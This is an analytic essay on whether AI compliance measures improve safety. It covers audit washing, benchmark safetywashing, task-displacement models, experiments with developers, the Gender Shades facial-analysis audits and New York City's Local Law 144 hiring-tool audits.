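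Critics of AI auditing call it audit washing when compliance takes the place of safety. *The Epistemic Suite* (2025), which proposes a way to examine claims made by AI systems, warns that companies could reduce its own method to a "hallucination check" button, which would serve as a "credibility shield" and hold nobody to account.

Still, an occasional visit is enough to verify some things. Coglianese and Lazer distinguish costly equipment, such as refrigeration, from routines, such as keeping surfaces clean. The refrigerator will remain after the inspector leaves, but staff may clean only when they expect an inspection. This suggests that a yearly audit can confirm the bank has a test system and a way to switch the model off. The audit is much weaker evidence that anyone runs the tests before each update.

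### Measures that become targets

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) illustrates the problem with proposals to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and writing to drill the basic skills in the test. In 1989, a teacher in South Carolina gave her class answers to the statewide test to improve her own rating.

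In AI, the usual measures are benchmarks, standard sets of tasks on which developers score their models. *Safetywashing* (2024) is named for the practice of presenting capability gains as safety gains. It examined how closely safety benchmark scores follow general ability, because scores that mostly follow ability will rise whenever models become more capable, even if the overall risk doesn't fall.

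One of its examples concerns whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose a strong model states 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time, while a weak one states 50% and is right half the time. Calibration error, which compares stated confidence with actual accuracy, is zero for both, so they are equally honest about their uncertainty. But the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, is 0.09 for the strong model and 0.25 for the weak one, where lower is better. A developer that replaced the weak model with the strong one could report the lower score as progress on honesty, when the new model only gets more answers right.

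Benchmarks can also hide how bad a failure is. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviewed 210 of them and found that 79% reduce safety to a pass or fail rate. Two chatbots could each pass 98% of the tests even if one's failures were rude jokes and the other's were lethal medical advice.

Both papers respond by proposing better measures, which is also the best answer to Goodhart's law. A score loses its meaning only to the extent that people can raise it without doing the work it is meant to measure. A company can train a model on published questions, but not as easily on new ones that the tester keeps secret. Written policies are easier to improve without changing what the company does. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rates the documents of twelve AI companies on 65 criteria, many of them based on practice in aviation and nuclear power.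 The ratings are a useful baseline for comparing what companies promise, but if investors or regulators began to reward high scores, the easiest way to get one would be to write a better document.

### Time taken away from testing

Compliance could make products less safe even if everyone takes it seriously, because it uses up time. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model explains why people shift their effort. An employee divides her effort between tasks, and her employer can pay only for what it can measure. If her cost depends on her total effort, she chooses the split that maximises:

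(rate for testing × measured testing) + (rate for documents × measured documents) − cost of total effort

If nobody can measure the quality of an employee's testing, her pay can't depend on it. If her pay does depend on the documents she produces, she can earn more, with no extra effort, by moving an hour from testing to documents. A flat salary gives her no such reason to move it. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the incentives should be for other tasks that compete for the same person's attention. They show that a fixed wage can be best even when some of the work can be measured well. A regulator creates the kind of incentive Holmstrom and Milgrom warn about when it fines companies for missing documents but can't see how well they test.

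A made-up example gives a sense of the size of the effect. Suppose a company expects this many failures a year:

failures = 20 − 1.0 × staff-months of testing − 0.3 × staff-months of documentation

Documentation helps here, but less than testing does. The company has ten staff-months to spend, and a new rule then requires six on documentation.

| Situation | Testing | Documentation | Expected failures |
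|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rule | 8 | 2 | 11.4 |
| After the rule, same staff | 4 | 6 | 14.2 |
| After the rule, four staff-months added | 8 | 6 | 10.2 |

The same rule raises failures by 2.8 if the budget stays fixed, but cuts them by 1.2 if the budget grows enough to cover the extra paperwork. With these numbers, failures stay the same if new staff cover 70% of that paperwork. The company would have had fewer failures still, only 7.4, if it had spent the four extra staff-months on testing.

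The formula treats documentation and testing as separate tasks, but one may improve the other. Writing down whom a loan model affects may help testers see where to look, which would make each month of testing more productive. In the version with no new staff, testing would have to become 1.7 times as productive for failures to fall back to 11.4. That large a gain seems unlikely in a team that already tests well, but it is quite possible in one that had been testing the wrong things.

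As another remedy, Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another. A company could hire compliance staff to handle the documents while its testers keep testing. This protects testing time, but it also makes decoupling easier, because the people responsible for the documents don't do the work.

### False reassurance

Paperwork can also lead other people to stop checking. In *When organizations rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues studied US court opinions on employment discrimination from the 35 years after the Civil Rights Act. Over time, judges increasingly took an employer's grievance procedure or anti-harassment policy as a sign that it had not discriminated, without asking whether the procedure worked. They were especially likely to do so when they had to infer the employer's intent.

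Using the same set of cases, Krieger and colleagues found that employers were much more likely to win when judges deferred in this way. The difference was larger for liberal judges, who otherwise tend to favour employees more, so even a sceptical reviewer may be influenced. But deference may not have decided the cases, because a judge who already thinks a claim is weak may mention the employer's policy as one more reason to reject it.

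Relying on a certificate is reasonable if certified systems are safer, since nobody can recheck everything. But people may relax their checks by more than the improvement justifies. Suppose a bank's model wrongly refuses 100 applicants and human reviewers catch 60 of the errors, so 40 people are wrongly denied loans. A compliance framework then cuts the wrong refusals to 80, but the reviewers, who now trust the model, catch only 16 of them, so 64 people are wrongly denied loans. The reviewers would have to keep catching at least half of the errors for applicants to be no worse off.

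### Failures that survive any check

Some severe failures may get through however well a company tests. In the 1980s, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable over time in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody can fully foresee. Wei and Heim apply this idea, known as normal accident theory, to general-purpose AI. They note that new capabilities can emerge after release and people use the same model in so many settings that testers can't anticipate every kind of harm. Audits before release may therefore fail to prevent some incidents, which makes monitoring and incident reporting after release more important.

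The earlier checks can still be useful. Suppose each major release has an independent 1% chance of a severe failure that no check catches. Over 100 releases, the chance of at least one is 63%. If better checks halve the risk per release, it falls to 39%. A severe failure at a company that followed its framework is therefore weak evidence against the framework, and a few years without one are weak evidence for it. Coglianese and Lazer even treat complexity as a reason to require planning, because many breakdowns come from poor coordination between people and machines, which planning can improve.

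### What each side predicts

Neither adoption figures nor raw incident counts can decide between the two accounts. Other observations would be more useful.

| What researchers could observe | If compliance improves safety | If compliance takes the place of safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time after adoption | Testing hours hold steady or rise | Documentation hours rise and testing hours fall |
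| Faults found before release | Teams find and fix more faults, including expensive ones | Teams mostly record faults that are cheap to fix or that an inspector would spot anyway |
| Launch decisions | Safety staff sometimes delay or stop a launch | Launch dates don't move, and firms bypass their own process when it gets in the way |
| Unannounced outside tests | Adopters do better, including on problems the framework doesn't name | Adopters do better only on the tests they knew about, or not at all |
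| Checks by customers, courts and regulators | Outsiders keep checking | Outsiders check less once a company has a certificate |

Unannounced tests would probably reveal the most, because a company can't prepare its paperwork for them. Staff time is easier to study, but a drop in testing hours could also mean that a team has learned to test more efficiently.

If compliance work displaces safety testing, then among companies that adopt the same framework, failures should fall at those that hire new staff to do most of the extra paperwork and rise at those that give it to existing testers. Displacement would be a minor problem if failures fell by as much in both groups.

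## Experiments with the people who build AI

Researchers have given developers an ethics code, a description of a dataset or an impact-assessment form and watched what they did next. This is much quicker than comparing failures at companies with and without compliance staff, which would take years. Researchers can also assign the documents at random, which makes selection bias less of a concern. But most of these experiments measure only whether developers notice a problem, not whether they act on it or whether a failure is prevented.

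### An ethics code and eleven dilemmas

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body, adopted a code of ethics in 1972 and updated it in 2018. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, 2018) tested the code on 63 software-engineering students and 105 professional developers. Participants imagined they had just joined a company as lead developer, then worked through 11 short dilemmas, most based on questions programmers had posted online. For each one, they chose between two actions or said they were unsure. About half, chosen at random, read that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. The rest read that it rested on the ACM code, and saw a short version of the code with a link to the full text.

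The code made no statistically significant difference on any dilemma, for students or professionals. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software cut a car's pollution only when it detected an official test. Among the 49 professionals who had seen the code, 21 said they would write the test-evading software, compared with 21 of the 56 who hadn't.

The study could easily have missed a modest effect. With groups of 49 and 56, a single comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 27 percentage points. On one dilemma about intellectual property, 71% of professionals with the code and 50% of those without it chose the same option, but even that gap was not significant after the researchers corrected for running 11 tests. The contrast between the groups was also mild, because the control group had just read about strong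 ethical standards. The answers were stated intentions, which participants could give without having to act on them.

In a side result, none of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal afterwards had agreed to write the software, compared with 12 of the other 44 students. Students who follow the news may be more careful anyway, so this doesn't prove that knowing the story changed their answers. But McNamara and colleagues suggested that well-known examples of harm might influence developers where a code of ethics does not, and a later experiment tested a similar idea.

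### A datasheet for skewed data

A datasheet describes how a dataset was collected, what it contains and what it is suitable for. Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, tested whether datasheets help engineers notice problems in unfamiliar data. She gave 23 machine-learning engineers a brief from a fictional chain of jewellery shops, which wanted to detect faces on its security cameras and then recognise repeat offenders and suspicious behaviour. The 171 sample photos were deliberately skewed, and about 89% appeared to show white people and 71% men. Eleven randomly chosen engineers also received a datasheet, which described the skew and included a warning that the people in the photos had not necessarily consented. Everyone had about 25 minutes to plan an approach while thinking aloud.

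Seven of the 11 engineers with a datasheet raised an ethical issue unprompted, compared with four of the 12 without one. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five, so this is at most weak evidence that datasheets prompt engineers to raise ethical issues. The sessions took place in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when many engineers probably had race and policing on their minds already.

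Boyd then interviewed the engineers, asking increasingly direct questions. By the end, all 12 without a datasheet had named at least one issue, as had everyone with a datasheet except one engineer who never opened it. The engineers without a datasheet evidently knew about such problems but hadn't thought to mention them, or hadn't thought them relevant. If so, a single checklist question might have much of the same effect as a datasheet, although Boyd warns that asking the same question every time could produce a habitual "no".

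The engineers' proposed fixes varied a lot. Four engineers, all with datasheets, suggested finding a different dataset. Two considered artificially darkening photos of light-skinned people. One suggested deleting the images on which the algorithm did badly, which would improve its test results without helping the people it failed to recognise. Nobody built the system, so the experiment can't show which of these plans would have gone ahead once a client was involved.

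### Following the work through to the algorithm

*Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020), a larger experiment from the same year, did measure what engineers built. About 400 engineers, most of them on a university machine-learning course, wrote algorithms to predict people's maths ability from the kind of information found on a job application. Each engineer applied the algorithm to 20,000 new people whose real test scores the researchers held. The researchers could also change only a person's recorded gender and see whether the prediction changed. They could therefore count failures that nobody had noticed or reported.

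| What engineers received, by random assignment | What happened |
|---|---|
| Unrepresentative training data | The comparison group |
| Representative training data | Less bias, and engineers worked longer on their algorithms |
| Unrepresentative data and a reminder that algorithms can be biased | More accurate predictions, mainly because errors varied less and not because bias fell |
| Unrepresentative data, the reminder and a plain-language paper on correcting such data | Engineers who understood the advice reduced bias, but most didn't follow it, and the algorithms were worse than with the reminder alone |

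The last two groups come closest to testing a governance checklist, and their results are not very encouraging. The reminder improved the product somewhat but didn't fix the problem it was meant to address. Adding technical guidance made results worse on average, because most engineers didn't follow it. Those who understood it did better, but they may have been stronger engineers to begin with.

Cowgill and colleagues found that biased data caused most of the bias. This suggests that a rule that gets companies to obtain better data could achieve more than one that asks their engineers to think about bias. About a third of the benefit of better data came from engineers working harder when they had it. These findings come from one prediction task, which was graded homework for most participants, and no employer used the algorithms on real applicants.

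### Filling in the form

These experiments predate ChatGPT and the EU's AI Act. Companies now ask staff to write impact assessments, which describe whom a system could harm and how. There is some newer evidence on how people fill them in.

Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) began *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* by observing one technology organisation for about 22 hours in 2023. A committed governance team supplied templates, training and personal coaching on responsible AI (RAI), but data scientists largely ignored the templates. One skipped the sections on fairness and validation, and another team filled in its forms afterwards, only to show clients that it had complied. This is the symbolic compliance Meyer and Rowan would expect, though the evidence comes from a single organisation.

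The researchers then ran an experiment with 29 practitioners from elsewhere, who each completed two fairness sections of Microsoft's impact-assessment form for a project of their own. They did the first section without help. For the second, they read two AI-written stories about harm their system might cause. The researchers randomly assigned some to ordinary stories and others to "sticky" ones, designed to be concrete, surprising and severe. In one sticky story, a maintenance algorithm keeps postponing repairs to a building's accessibility lift because hardly anyone uses it, until the one employee who depends on it gets stuck inside for hours.

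| Average per person | Ordinary stories: first section → second | Sticky stories: first section → second |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent | 7.5 → 8.3 | 5.4 → 16.6 |
| Harms listed | 1.46 → 1.31 | 1.31 → 2.31 |
| New categories of harm in the second section | 0.31 | 1.38 |

The difference between the two kinds of story is large and unlikely to be due to chance. The change from the first section to the second is harder to interpret, because the section without stories always came first and people may have improved with practice or got tired. Participants presumably spent some of the extra minutes reading. Nahar and colleagues also counted harms without judging how likely each one was, so a longer list could lead testers to look for far-fetched harms.

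In the first section, six of the 29 left the harms part of the form blank, even though they were paid to take part and a researcher was watching. Because everyone used the form, the experiment can show how to get more out of a form but not whether having one is better than having none.

Two months later, the researchers asked 25 of the participants whether they had changed anything. Nine replied. The six who had read sticky stories described changes such as recruiting a wider range of people for data collection or tightening labelling standards, while none of the other three reported a concrete change to a project. These replies are the study's only evidence that participants changed their work, and people who had made changes were probably more likely to reply.

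Language models can also help with the assessment itself. In *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) ran ten workshops in which 54 people worked in teams, with or without AI help, to list the benefits and risks of two systems and propose safeguards. The researchers scored the results on qualities such as how plausible and how distinctive the impacts were. AI help improved the assessments of a chatbot companion but did little for those of a system that allocates donor kidneys, where the researchers suggest deep expertise matters more. This limitation is worrying because a missed risk in kidney allocation could kill someone. Ten workshops is also a small sample from which to draw a general rule.

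Experiments like these seem to be rare. Govers and colleagues found that teams already use language models to draft and brainstorm impact assessments, mostly without systematically testing whether the assessments get better. *RiskLens* (2026) describes a research tool, Farsight, that searches for past AI incidents resembling the application a developer is working on. This could help companies learn from each other's failures, if developers changed their designs as a result.

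### What practitioners said they wanted

The best source on what would make a checklist useful in a real company is interviews and workshops, which record opinions, not effects. In *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) worked with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies to design a fairness checklist. Most liked the idea. Fairness work at their companies depended on a few people who cared, and one of them described having to be an "annoying squeaky wheel" because there was no set point at which anyone was supposed to object. A checklist could create that point and make raising a concern part of the job.

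Practitioners wanted support from senior managers, items that came up when a team was already pausing, and worked examples, because people often don't know what to ask. Several worried about box-ticking. One said that an item based on meeting a certain number of criteria is easy to game, and another recalled security checklists that had left people wrongly believing they were safe. The researchers therefore set no fixed thresholds and wrote items that require teams to "scrutinize" a design or define their own fairness criteria. This makes the list harder to game, but also harder for an outsider such as a regulator or auditor to verify.

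*Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, a later study by Madaio, Chen and colleagues, looked at how practitioners adapt a fairness checklist to their own work, since general-purpose checklists can be too vague to use. The 48 practitioners in the first study had volunteered, often through colleagues, and were probably keener on fairness than most. The data scientists whom Nahar's team observed had much the same tools available but weren't interested.

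### Deadlines, managers and money

An engineer in Boyd's experiment could suggest throwing out the dataset without losing anything, but at a company the same suggestion might mean weeks of lost work and an annoyed client. One developer told Madaio and colleagues, "I get paid to go fast," and added that competitors released something new every week. Others feared for their careers if they pushed harder on fairness, and noted that senior staff who urged juniors to do the right thing regardless risked much less. One practitioner said that product managers' rewards encouraged them to look as if they had done the right thing.

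The researchers also paid for participants' time in the session, and those who read sticky stories spent 11 more minutes on their form. At work, those minutes would have to come from other tasks, and if they came from testing, the result would be displacement. Participants also had a researcher beside them, which tends to make people more thorough than they would be alone.

For these reasons, laboratory results probably overstate the effect of a voluntary form, but they could understate the effect of a compulsory one. A company can send back a blank form or delay a launch until somebody has dealt with the problem, and no manager did either in these experiments. One of the practitioners expected engineers to take a process seriously because it was formal, and said they would "optimize for it".

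A company with dozens of product teams could test whether the checklist reduces failures by giving it to half of them at random. It would then need to count failures after launch, which may be difficult. In the interviews, practitioners said their teams typically tracked adoption, revenue and speed after launch, but not fairness, even when they had tested for it beforehand.

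## Audits of deployed systems: facial analysis and hiring tools

Outsiders with access to a product can measure how it treats different people after launch, even if its maker doesn't. Two researchers did this with software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph, and errors then fell sharply at the companies they named. In 2023, New York City began requiring employers to obtain audits of the software that screens their job applicants. More than three years later, there is no good evidence on whether those audits have reduced discrimination, partly because of how the city wrote the law.

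### Three companies named, two left out

Buolamwini and Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018) tested services from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++) that guess a person's gender from a photo. Anyone could sign up and use these services, so the researchers didn't need the companies' cooperation. The standard photo collections of the time consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people (79.6% in one, 86.2% in another). A service could therefore score well on them while doing badly on darker-skinned people. Buolamwini and Gebru assembled 1,270 portraits of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, with a much better balance of gender and skin type, and calculated the error rate for each group.

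None of the services misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but the worst error rate for darker-skinned women was 34.7%. That is a very poor result for a product already on sale, since a coin toss would be wrong only 50% of the time.

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) retested the services with the same portraits in August 2018. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit. The paper also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered.

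| Company | Named in the first audit? | Error for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error for darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | No | Not measured | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not measured | 22.5% |

Error for darker-skinned women fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points at the three named companies. Error for lighter-skinned men stayed below 1% at every company, so the gap narrowed because the services got better at recognising darker-skinned women, not because they got worse at recognising lighter-skinned men. IBM's new version still misclassified about 46 of the 271 darker-skinned women in the collection, down from 94.

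### Could something else explain the improvement?

Image recognition was improving quickly in those years, so the three companies might have released better versions anyway. Amazon and Kairos provide a rough comparison because they sold the same kind of service in the same market, but nobody had published their error rates. If industry-wide progress explained the improvement, their services should have improved too, but in August 2018 they made about as many errors on darker-skinned women as the three named companies had made the year before.

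The check is rough because nobody tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, but it's unlikely that they started out even worse and improved as much as the named companies. The named companies' average error fell by 22.5 points, from 30% to about 7.5%. Amazon and Kairos averaged 27% in 2018, so the same fall would put their starting point at about 49%, which is no better than tossing a coin. To have improved by the same proportion, they would have had to start above 100%, which is impossible. General progress could still account for part of the named companies' improvement.

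The comparison also calls for caution because the comparison group has only two companies, and the companies named in the first audit were not chosen at random. IBM's result after the audit was also closer to Kairos's than to Microsoft's. However, Amazon and Kairos could read about the first audit too, and if that prompted them to improve, the comparison understates the audit's effect.

Raji and Buolamwini's design is less able to rule out that companies tuned their systems to the test. The companies knew which photos the researchers had used, and the follow-up used them again. A company could have fixed its errors on well-lit official portraits without improving its service on security footage. This could happen without cheating, because engineers fixing a published problem will naturally work on pictures that resemble the published ones. Testing on a second set of photos that the companies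 had never seen would have shown whether they had tuned to the first.

The audit also covered only one task, guessing gender. In December 2019, the US standards agency NIST published test results for 189 algorithms that check whether two photos show the same person. Many produced false matches 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, although some of the most accurate showed no detectable gap. So racial gaps remained in the industry's face software after the companies responded to *Gender Shades*. A false match can also do more harm than a wrong guess about gender, for example by making an innocent person a suspect. Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would retire its gender-guessing feature.

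All these products are long out of date, so their error rates aren't evidence about the systems on sale now. But the episode is unusually good evidence on audits, because outsiders counted the same failures in the same way before and after. Publishing the results probably made the three companies fix this fault sooner than they otherwise would have. The researchers did not measure whether fewer people came to harm.

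### What New York asks of employers

New York City's Local Law 144 applies the same idea to hiring. The city council passed it in late 2021, and the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing it in July 2023 after two delays. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" to hire or promote people in the city must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

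The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. Under the city's rules, this happens when an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could therefore buy the same software and only one would need an audit. The law doesn't cover a tool if a recruiter gives its score and an interview 50% of the weight each, because the score doesn't outweigh the interview.

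Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (*Auditing Work*, 2024) interviewed 17 auditors and other experts about the law between July 2023 and January 2024. They concluded that industry lobbying had narrowed the law's definition of covered tools so much that most companies considered theirs exempt. Auditors also struggled to get the data they needed from employers and the vendors that build the tools. The law places no duties on those vendors, most of which are based outside the city.

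### The impact ratio

The main number in each audit is the impact ratio, which compares how often a tool selects people from different groups:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

If a tool advances 200 of 400 white applicants, 46 of 100 Asian applicants and 35 of 100 Black applicants, the selection rates are 50%, 46% and 35%. The impact ratio is 0.46 ÷ 0.50 = 0.92 for the Asian applicants and 0.35 ÷ 0.50 = 0.70 for the Black applicants. Auditors have to calculate these ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women.

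Under the long-standing four-fifths rule of thumb, US federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group, though it doesn't prove illegal discrimination. The 0.70 in the example falls below that threshold. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. As Groves and colleagues point out, the law doesn't require an employer whose tool does badly to fix it or stop using it, only to publish the figures. Other discrimination laws still apply.

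Many tools score applicants and let the employer choose the cutoff. For these tools, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, which can hide a large gap among the highest scorers. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and 260 of the men and 240 of the women score above the median. The rates are 52% and 48%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.92, close to parity. If the employer interviews only the 50 highest scorers, and 35 of them are men, the interview rates are 7% for men and 3% for women, and the impact ratio for interviews is 0.43.

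The audits also leave out age, disability and pregnancy. A tool that rejected everyone over 55, whatever their race or sex, could pass with ratios close to 1. In 2023 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces laws against workplace discrimination, settled a case about software that automatically screened out older applicants. Auditors may also omit any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. They look at each tool on its own, so they don't examine what recruiters do with its output.

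### Counting the audits

Five months after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues reported in *Null Compliance* (2024) how many employers had published anything. They trained 155 Cornell University students to search employers' websites as a determined job seeker might, for up to 30 minutes per employer.

| | Employers | Published an audit report | Published a notice to candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
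| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Wright and colleagues could count employers that complied but not employers that broke the law, so their data don't support a 95% violation rate. An employer with no audit on its website may use no such tool, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition. Either explanation, if true, would make the missing audit lawful. The employer may also never have heard of the law, be waiting for an auditor, or have an audit that it chose not to publish. Some employers had probably posted a report where the students didn't find it. The public can't distinguish between these cases. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that the public can't tell whether a missing document is a violation because it can't tell whether the law applies.

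Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Two supplied audit reports that the students had missed. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs to comply. This is one of the few changes in practice that the study found. This change doesn't show that applicants were treated more fairly, because nobody audits the recruiters who replaced the software.

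The share among New York employers in general was probably even lower than 5%, because the researchers drew their sample mainly from companies that hire Cornell graduates and included employers that an earlier search had already found publishing audits.

### Why an employer might hide its audit

Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, but auditors had told Groves's team that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall short of that mark. Several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to publish the audit. One employer had taken its report down before the students began their search. An archived copy shows ratios below 0.8 for two groups, although the employer may have removed the report because it stopped using the tool in New York.

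An employer can have sound financial reasons for not publishing an audit. The maximum fine of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year for one continuing violation. If the employer puts its chance of paying that at one in a hundred, the expected cost of not publishing is about $5,500 a year. A published ratio of 0.6 could become evidence in a discrimination lawsuit that costs far more. Audits with favorable results are therefore the most likely to be published, so even if every published audit were accurate, together they would make hiring software look fairer than it is.

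### What the published audits contain

A later and larger study, *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), collected every audit its researchers could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. It found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering tools from 22 vendors. Only about 2% of the 500 largest US companies had published an audit. According to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies use software to track job applications, though much of that software would not fall under the law.

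In this collection, 53% of audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. That is compatible with the other study's nine low ratios out of 386, because one figure counts audits and the other counts ratios. The 386 ratios came from 13 reports, or about 30 per report. If 2.3% of ratios are low and they are scattered at random, about half of all reports will contain at least one. A single low ratio is also weak evidence of bias, since an auditor who checks 30 groups, some of them small, will find a few low figures by chance. All the low ratios that Gerchick and colleagues found came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, rather than by sex alone.

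The data behind the ratios are a bigger problem. Three quarters of the reports used records of real applicants, but the law lets an employer rely on records pooled from many companies. Readers often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. JetBlue, Pfizer and two other companies published audits of one vendor's tools that seem to include results from the same analysis. Another 16% of reports used test data, which the law permits when there are too few real records. One of these audits used randomly generated applicant scores, which will show almost no bias regardless of how the real tool scores applicants.

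Many applicants also don't state their race or sex, and 83% of the audits lacked this information for at least some people. Some lacked it for far more applicants than they had it for. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter by asking what would happen if all the unknown applicants belonged to a single group:

lowest possible selection rate = selected ÷ (known applicants + unknown applicants)

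highest possible selection rate = (selected + unknown applicants) ÷ (known applicants + unknown applicants)

Suppose a tool advances 45 of 100 Black applicants and 50% of the most-selected group, giving a published ratio of 0.90. Another 50 applicants did not give their race. If all 50 were Black and the tool rejected every one, the true selection rate for Black applicants would be 45 ÷ 150 = 30%, and the ratio would be 0.60. If all 50 were Black and the tool advanced every one, the rate would be 63% and the ratio 1.27. The true ratio could therefore be anywhere from 0.60 to 1.27.

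Where audits disclosed how many applicants' backgrounds were unknown, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 under this extreme assumption. The share was 28% under the milder assumption that these applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others. That still leaves a lot of uncertainty, yet some companies presented their audits as evidence that their tools were unbiased. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases".

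### How the city checked

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints, and its commissioner at the time told the city council in June 2025 that it had not received many. Mayuga (2025) said in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* that the department had no expertise in artificial intelligence or discrimination, had received no new resources for the law from the previous administration, and took an "education-first approach".

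Few rejected applicants know enough to complain, and the city also lost some of the complaints people tried to make. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the department's first two years of enforcement and published the results in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. In one of these calls, the operator told the caller to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt of DCI Consulting, which sells audits under the law (*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*).

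The Comptroller's staff also repeated the department's check of 32 companies and found at least 17 potential violations, where the department had found one problem. The potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. DLA Piper adds that the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

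These 17 are potential violations, not 17 companies that broke the law. The count doesn't give a citywide violation rate because the department took its 32 companies from lists of employers that had already published audits, the ones making the most visible effort to comply. Its cursory check left out companies that had published nothing, where one would expect to find the worst violations.

The department told the Comptroller it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised better handling of complaints and closer reviews of audits. But it declined to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller's staff had found, to study why complaints were so rare, or to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints.

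Enforcement may have become tougher since then. Sam Levine became commissioner in January 2026, and his first priorities were hidden fees and hard-to-cancel subscriptions, according to Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership*. By November, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) listed automated decisions among the department's targets and advised companies to inventory their hiring tools. The department now has more money and staff, and a new research and analytics division.

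There is little sign of penalties so far. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law when they published in 2025, and Timko and Schmidt summarise the Comptroller's finding as "rare" action with little follow-up. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) reviewed the law and the Comptroller's findings in August 2026 and mentioned no fine. The law has therefore never been properly tested with credible penalties, so its poor record doesn't show that a well-enforced version would fail.

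### Did discrimination fall?

None of these studies measured hiring discrimination before and after the law. Wright and colleagues argue that the law's design prevents researchers from knowing whether discrimination has fallen, risen or become harder to monitor. Researchers can't identify all the employers that use these tools, and those that publish audits are probably unrepresentative.

The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison is a set of repeat audits. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 reports for 2023 and could match 13 of them with a report for 2024. Even these pairs are little help in judging whether the tools improved. Some of the 2024 reports appear to use data from the same period as the year before, so they couldn't show any improvement. The reports also didn't make clear whether the vendor had changed the tool between audits, so a ratio that rose from 0.75 to 0.85 could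 reflect either a fix to the tool or a different mix of applicants.

Even a baseline from 2023 would not capture the law's full effect, because the council passed it in 2021, giving employers about a year and a half to change or drop their worst tools before the first audit was due. Vendors presumably still hold applicants' scores from those years, and a researcher with access to them could compare New York with cities that have no such law. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) calls for a study of how automated employment tools affect employees, but a study starting now will also have trouble reconstructing what hiring was like before 2021.

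### Why the audits worked out so differently

| | Facial-analysis audit | New York hiring audits |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided which products to test | Outside researchers | Each employer, by deciding whether the law applied to it |
| Who chose the test | Outside researchers | The city set the formula, and employers and their auditors chose much of the data |
| Test data | The same photos for every company | Different for each audit, sometimes pooled or simulated |
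| Whose names became public | Every company tested, whatever its results | Only employers that published |
| Second measurement | Outsiders repeated the same test | About half the 2023 reports had a visible successor, and most pairs are hard to compare |
| Comparison group | Two companies not named before, tested once | None |

Facial-analysis companies such as IBM could not declare their products exempt or keep their results unpublished, so they could look better only by doing better on the test. A New York employer with a biased hiring tool has easier options. It can give the tool slightly less weight in its decisions, pool its data with other companies' data, or publish nothing. The law makes the results of employers that comply public but does not identify those that publish nothing.

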